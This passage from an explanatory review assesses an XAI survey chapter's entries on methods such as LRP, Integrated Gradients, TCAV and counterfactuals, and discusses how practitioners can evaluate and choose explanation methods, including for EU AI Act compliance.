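The chapter mentions a first version of LRP for transformers, from 2022. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations applied LRP rules to the attention blocks but not to the other main component, the MLP blocks. In 2024, Achtibat, Samek and colleagues introduced AttnLRP, which has specific rules for attention and normalisation layers. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies a closely related version to forecasting models. This version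 needs only one backward pass per prediction, so LRP is still fast.

Researchers are still revising LRP's rules. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that earlier versions lacked attributions for position, and *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) works on conserving relevance in vision transformers. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) takes a more general approach, applying LRP to the individual operations that deep learning software already records. This should make LRP easier to adapt to each new network, although someone still has to choose the rules.

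### Integrated Gradients

A gradient measures only how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, which can be misleading. Suppose a score rises with income up to 1 and then stays flat, so f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). At an income of 2, the gradient is 0, as if income didn't matter, yet the score is 1 and would be 0 with no income.

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x, then multiplies it by the distance:

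IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives an attribution of 1. The attributions always add up to the difference between the predictions for the input and the baseline, as in SHAP.

The first of the three drawbacks the chapter lists for Integrated Gradients is that the result depends heavily on the baseline. In CLEVR-XAI, the method put 71% of the relevance on the right object when the baseline was the average colour, but only 27% when it was a black image. A black baseline also gives every black pixel an attribution of zero, because x_i − x′_i is zero, even if the network relies on that pixel. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists the baseline among the choices that papers need to report but often don't.

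The second drawback is that the method works only for differentiable models, which rules out decision trees. The third is that the straight line is only one possible path, and it may run through inputs that never occur, such as half-faded photos. The choice of path can change the attributions a lot. For f = x1·x2, going straight from (0,0) to (1,1) attributes 0.5 to each feature, while raising x1 first and then x2 attributes 0 to x1 and 1 to x2.

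Holzinger and colleagues also call the method efficient because it needs gradients at only "a few selected points", but images can need many more. Arras and colleagues started with 300 steps per image and went up to 30,000 where necessary to keep the error below 1%.

### TCAV

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) measures the role of a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes in pictures of zebras. The user collects images with and without stripes and runs both sets through the network. The user then trains a simple classifier to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The classifier's coefficients form the concept vector, which points toward "more striped".

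For each zebra image, TCAV multiplies this vector by the gradient of the zebra score with respect to the layer. If the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient is (2, −1), the result is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. The result is positive, so moving the layer's activations slightly toward "striped" would raise the zebra score. If the result is positive for 80 of 100 zebra images, the TCAV score is 0.8. The score ignores the size of the effect, so a concept with a tiny positive influence on every image would score 1.

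A concept vector can also arise by chance, so TCAV repeats the calculation with different sets of images that lack the concept and applies a t-test. Holzinger and colleagues write that the test checks whether the sensitivity differs from zero. The TCAV score should instead be compared with 0.5, because an irrelevant direction should raise the class score about as often as it lowers it. A TCAV score of zero would mean that the concept did not raise the class score in any image.

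Nothing in TCAV's procedure requires images, although Holzinger et al. write that it isn't applicable to text. A network that classifies text also has activations and gradients, and a user can collect sentences with and without insults just as they can collect pictures with and without stripes. The paper's other cautions are sound. Collecting examples takes work, some concepts (the paper mentions happiness) are hard to capture in pictures, and shallow networks may not learn abstract concepts at all.

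### Graphs, sentences and expert knowledge

GraphLIME extends LIME to graph neural networks and replaces its linear model with one that can capture nonlinear relationships. Its main limitation, according to the chapter, is that it identifies important node features but not important parts of the graph.

XGNN builds an example graph for a class step by step, with rewards for raising the network's score for that class and for keeping the graph valid. For molecules, the example could be a ring of atoms that the network uses as a sign of toxicity. But the graph with the highest score may not contain everything that matters to the network's decisions, and often there is no correct answer to compare it with.

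Textual Explanations of Visual Models rewards its text generator during training both for describing the picture and for using words that distinguish its class. For a bird, these might be the colour of its beak. Holzinger and colleagues warn that only someone who knows the subject can check the generated sentences.

X-NeSyL calculates SHAP values during training and penalises the network when they conflict with a knowledge graph from experts. Its main drawback is that it needs expert knowledge, which can be contradictory and hard to gather.

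### Counterfactual explanations

The entry on causal models covers a method by Madumal and colleagues for reinforcement learning agents. It learns how actions affect the agent's surroundings, then traces a chain from an action to the reward. Suppose a delivery robot recharges instead of setting off. To explain why it recharged, the method reports that a full battery allows more deliveries, which earn the reward. To explain why it didn't set off, the method compares this chain with the one for setting off and reports only the differences.

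Holzinger and colleagues object that the evaluation used very small problems, with a state space of size 9 and an action space of size 4. They don't specify whether the 9 counts states or the variables that describe a state. The difference matters because nine yes-or-no variables allow 512 states.

A bank would use a simpler form of counterfactual, which the chapter never defines and which needs no causal model. It looks for the input x′ closest to the applicant's input x that gets the desired decision:

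minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≤ 20%

Here f is the predicted risk of default and d measures how far apart two applications are. Suppose the risk of 32% falls by 3 points for every 1,000 euros less debt and by 4 points for every extra year in the job. The applicant would then get the loan with 4,000 euros less debt or three more years in the job. If d treats a year as equal to 1,000 euros, the answer is three more years. If it treats a year as equal to 2,000 euros, the answer is less debt. The answer therefore depends on the choice of distance, much as the result of Integrated Gradients depends on the choice of baseline.

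A search like this can work with only the model's outputs, so a bank that rents its model can also use it. Unlike attributions, it gives the applicant something to act on. But the bank has to exclude changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger, and the nearest x′ may be a combination of entries that no real applicant has. The answer also holds only for the current model, which the bank may retrain during the year an applicant spends paying off 4,000 euros.

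## What is the chapter used for, and does it help a reader choose a method?

Researchers cite the chapter often, but citations don't show whether it helped anyone choose a method. By early April 2026, the scholarly index OpenAlex listed 351 works that cite it: 23 from 2022, 93 from 2023, 114 from 2024, 100 from 2025 and 21 from the first months of 2026. Crossref, which relies on reference lists sent by publishers, counted 265. OpenAlex also gathers references from other places, such as preprint servers. Indexes take a while to add recent works, so the small drop in 2025 may not reflect fading interest.

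*Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) cites the chapter in passing, for the umbrella term "Explainable AI (XAI)". For LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, it cites the original papers instead. It also gives SHAP as an example of a global explanation, whereas Holzinger and colleagues define SHAP values for a single prediction and add that one can combine many of them into a global picture. We can't infer from one paper how the other 350 works use the chapter, but this example shows why the citation count is a poor measure of the chapter's practical use.

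### Other surveys

The chapter is one of many places to start. Kowald and colleagues, for example, take the division into model-agnostic and model-specific methods from a 2020 survey by Arrieta and colleagues. Speith, in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, describes the mass of publications as an "almost insurmountable wall" for newcomers. Many authors have responded with taxonomies, which sort methods into categories, and Speith reviews these taxonomies because so many now compete.

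Schwalbe and Finzel's *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* merges the terms and categories of more than 50 earlier surveys and illustrates them with more than 50 methods. The journal version is 59 pages long. It is better than the chapter for learning what kinds of explanation exist, while the chapter is better for someone who already knows the name of a method, such as LRP, and wants to read in one page what it does and where the code is.

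Which methods people hear of also depends on which survey they read. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) reviewed 30 surveys that together cover over 100 algorithms. About 82% of the algorithms appeared in fewer than five of the surveys. They then assessed ten widely used model-agnostic methods, only three of which (LIME, SHAP and Anchors) have an entry in the chapter.

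### How far the entries get a reader

Holzinger and colleagues want to help engineers and students "select the best possible method". Their entries help a reader narrow the options. A bank that rents its model can rule out LRP, DTD, TCAV and Integrated Gradients, which need access to the network's internals. If it has no causal graph, it can also rule out ASV and Shapley Flow. That leaves LIME, Anchors, SHAP, Break-Down and PDA as the obvious candidates.

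After that, the chapter gives the bank little more help in choosing. The bank learns the drawbacks of each method, but it can't tell which of them will matter for its own model, or how much. The chapter gives no questions to work through in order and no scores for any two of the 17 methods on the same task. It does report that GraphLIME clearly beat an older method, GNNExplainer, on two of three tests, but GNNExplainer isn't one of the 17.

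The chapter's most useful advice matches methods to readers' needs, but there is little of it. Holzinger and colleagues suggest counterfactuals for short explanations and Anchors for clear limits, and they note that LRP needs far less computing time than Meaningful Perturbations.

Practitioners could use more help choosing a method. In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. When asked why they had picked a method (they could give several reasons), 18 said that it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 that it was popular, and only 10 that it had rigorous research behind it. Eight hadn't known which method to choose, and 15 hadn't known how to check the quality of an explanation. The chapter's code links and chart of GitHub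 stars mainly serve people who choose by convenience and popularity, who seem able to do so without help.

The chapter does, however, cover the right kind of method for this audience. Of the 34 respondents, 24 had used feature attribution, which most of the chapter's 17 methods produce. Those 24 had used 16 different attribution methods between them.

### Can a reader measure which explanation is better?

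For evaluating explanations, Holzinger and colleagues refer readers to CLEVR-XAI and to Quantus, a toolbox of metrics by Hedström and colleagues. In principle, the bank could choose a method by explaining a few hundred decisions with each candidate, scoring the explanations with Quantus and keeping the one that scores best.

But which method scores best depends on the metric. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) draws on eleven surveys of these metrics and finds that papers use the same name for different calculations and different names for the same property. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) report that one systematic review found over 400 metrics. They add that studies testing the metrics, including one by Hedström, Samek and colleagues, agree that many popular ones are unreliable.

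In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), Klein, Lüth and colleagues measured how much the metrics disagree. Their benchmark, LATEC, applies 17 methods to photos, 3D scans and point clouds (sets of points that outline a 3D shape). These are not the same 17 methods as the chapter's, but both sets include LIME, SHAP, LRP and Integrated Gradients. For each kind of data, they used three datasets and three network designs. They scored the resulting heatmaps with 20 metrics: 11 for faithfulness, 6 for robustness (whether small changes to the input leave the explanation stable) and 3 for complexity. That made 7,560 combinations.

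On images, for example, one faithfulness metric ranked LRP first of the 17 methods and another ranked it sixteenth. Its average faithfulness rank was about 12. For four other methods, including simple occlusion, only about 27% of cases showed clearly better agreement between the metrics than random rankings would. A researcher who reports only one metric can therefore make a method look good or bad without being dishonest.

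Some results were more consistent. LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked near the bottom for faithfulness on images, and Klein and colleagues advise against using either on such high-dimensional data. LIME did much better on point clouds, with an average rank of about 5 out of 14. Rankings usually carried over between datasets of the same kind, but not from photos to scans or point clouds. No method ranked high on everything. Klein and colleagues think the best starting point is Expected Gradients, which has no entry in the chapter. It is related to Integrated Gradients but averages over many baselines, so the user doesn't have to pick one.

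LRP's low rank here is consistent with its high score on CLEVR-XAI, because most of LATEC's faithfulness metrics test something different, namely how the output responds to changes in the input. Klein and colleagues compare methods only with each other, so the top-ranked method could still be unfaithful.

### Tests with a known right answer

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tried to get around the quarrel over metrics by building data for which they could work out the correct explanation. They started from computer-drawn birds with six parts, such as a beak, wings and a tail, whose combination determines the species. To find out how much the wings matter, they erase them and record how far the network's score falls:

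g_j = f(x) − f(x without part j)

If the score falls from 0.9 to 0.5 without the wings and from 0.9 to 0.8 without the beak, the wings matter four times as much as the beak. The network's training pictures include birds with missing parts, which avoids the odd-patch problem that affects LIME and Meaningful Perturbations.

They ran the test on black silhouettes of the birds, on the same outlines turned into time series, and on a table with three numerical features. They tested nine methods, though not all of them on every kind of data. To calculate the main score, overlap, they express the explanation and the right answer as shares that each add up to 1, then add up the smaller share for each part. If the right answer is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the explanation is (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the overlap is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.7. For images, they also measured how well a heatmap separates relevant pixels from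 random ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Images: overlap | Images: separation | Time series: overlap | Table: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | 0.51 | not tested | 0.64 |
| Plain gradient | 0.38 | 0.50 | not tested | 0.98 |

On images, LIME ranks last when methods are scored by overlap and first when they are scored by separation. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME and Kernel SHAP first divide the picture into regions, which separates the bird from the background, but then fail to assign importance to the right parts of the bird. They conclude that no method was consistently faithful and that none can be best for every task.

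That conclusion is probably right, but the scores need careful interpretation. The table's "right answer" is the change in the output when a feature drops by one hundredth of its range. This is nearly the definition of a gradient, so the plain gradient was almost certain to score best. In the earlier example of a score that levels off as income rises, Integrated Gradients would do worse on this test because it credits income on the flat part.

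The bird test removes one part at a time, so it shares PDA's weakness with features that duplicate each other. If the network can recognise a species by either its beak or its tail, the test treats zero as the correct importance for both, and SHAP would score lower for giving them any. The settings were also unfavourable to Kernel SHAP. It used only 25 samples per explanation on images, and on the time series it treated each of up to 1,251 time steps as a separate feature.

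So even a test with a known answer has to settle first what "important" means, and a reader can't skip that step either.

### Choosing for a legal purpose

The EU's AI Act counts credit scoring as a high-risk use. As Sovrano and colleagues explain, Article 86 requires anyone who bases decisions on such a system to give the people affected, such as the refused loan applicant, "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The chapter came out before the Act became law and mentions only the older data protection rules.

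Sovrano and colleagues use legal requirements to choose a method. They list what each legal duty requires of an explanation, check whether a method works at the right scope (one decision or the whole system), and then combine its scores on the required properties. They scored ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, based on the literature. Here are the scores for four of the methods on three of the properties. DiCE generates counterfactual explanations.

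| Method | Names only features that matter | Stable for similar inputs | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| SHAP | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Anchors | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| DiCE | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Suppose the bank only wants an explanation that is short and names no irrelevant features. Adding the two scores gives Anchors and DiCE 9 points each, SHAP 8 and LIME 5. If similar applicants should also get similar explanations, SHAP leads with 12, against 10 for Anchors and DiCE. The paper's own formula instead weights the properties by what each article of the Act requires. The chapter lacks this kind of procedure, which an engineer could apply to the 17 methods in an afternoon.

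The scores are much weaker evidence than the procedure. ChatGPT produced the first estimates and the researchers then revised all of them, so the scores are expert opinions rather than measurements. They are also relative to the ten methods compared, and Sovrano and colleagues warn that a high total doesn't prove compliance. SHAP's score of 5 for naming only features that matter is too high in general. It fits the marginal version at best, as the proxy example showed. In the September test, SHAP's lead over LIME on the table was small, at 0.60 to 0.56.

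### Is there a best method at all?

In *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify* (2024), Biecek and Samek, who also co-wrote the chapter, call the search for a single best method a fallacy. They argue that different methods measure different things, such as relevance, sensitivity or interaction, so an analyst should use several to examine a model. They accept that one method can suit a particular task better than another, so helping readers choose is still a reasonable aim, but the choice has to start from the task.

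Biecek and Samek divide the field by audience. Explanations for customers and patients should be simple and help them accept or challenge a decision, while those for developers should be faithful, help them find faults, and be as complicated as necessary. Biecek and Samek think that researchers have neglected the developers. The chapter mixes the two audiences. Its introduction covers trust and data protection, but the entry on TCAV suggests checking whether a network recognises wolves by the snow around them, which is a check for developers. A line in each entry stating who the method is for would have helped.

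Biecek and Samek also warn against judging explanations by an expert's idea of the right answer. If a heatmap misses the tumour that a doctor has outlined, the method may be correctly showing that the network relies on the wrong part of the image. This warning doesn't apply to the bird test, where the right answer comes from the network's own behaviour.

Biecek and Samek want more methods for questioning models, but Moshkovitz and colleagues think researchers already produce methods faster than anyone can work out what they are for. They had a language model answer 20 questions about each of 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve, and 11% included a user study. The researchers checked 25 of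 the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, so the 11% figures are rough, but the gap between them and 77% is far too large to be explained by the model's errors.

*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) cites a similar finding from a review of 381 XAI papers, only 5% of which focused explicitly on evaluating methods in depth.

Moshkovitz and colleagues answer several objections to their call for foundations first:

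- Many existing methods may be broken, so it could be better to discard them than to build theory on them. They reply that by foundations they mean clear goals and tests for future methods, not theorems about the current ones.
- New methods can bring quick, practical insights. They grant this, but expect more in the long run from principles that stop people from pursuing dead ends.
- Deep learning also worked before anyone had a theory of it. They reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because predictions kept getting better, and that XAI has no such signal.

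The last reply is the strongest, and the LATEC results support it, since even metrics meant to measure the same property often disagree. Still, 26 of the 34 people surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues said that explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. They point out that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to respond, and that earlier research found practitioners who were enthusiastic about explanations they had misread.

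The two papers also differ on user studies. Biecek and Samek object when reviewers demand them for tools that only developers will see, while Moshkovitz and colleagues want more of them. But both groups would judge an explanation by whether it measurably benefits the person it is meant for. A bank could test this without any general theory by planting a known fault, such as reliance on the postcode, in a copy of its model and seeing which method helps its staff find it.

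### The authors' outlook, four years on

In their closing outlook, Holzinger and colleagues expected new methods to capture causes. They wanted researchers to measure whether an explanation gives a particular user causal understanding "with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction", and they wanted interfaces that let an expert ask what-if questions.

The chapter correctly describes the problem of measuring explanations, which is still unsolved. Most metrics in use score the explanation without considering the user. Interfaces also lag behind. In the 2026 survey, 13 of the 34 people had trouble fitting explanations into their workflow. Counterfactual tools come closest to answering the what-if questions, and Moshkovitz and colleagues cite them as a rare case where researchers defined precisely what an explanation should do.

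The chapter's last prediction is that a human-in-the-loop can "sometimes - not always, of course" contribute experience and conceptual knowledge. Holzinger and colleagues add that the best AI algorithms still lacked such conceptual understanding. That 2022 claim is out of date, because in 2026 AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics, which takes a good deal of conceptual understanding.

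The qualifier "sometimes" has held up better. Kowald and colleagues also note that keeping a human in the loop is often impossible or undesirable, and they give medical diagnosis, where a physician reviews the system's suggestions, as a case where it makes sense. In the loan example, too, a person is needed for reasons beyond the model's limited knowledge. However capable the model is, someone has to decide whether job category is a legitimate ground for refusing a loan and answer to the applicant for that decision.
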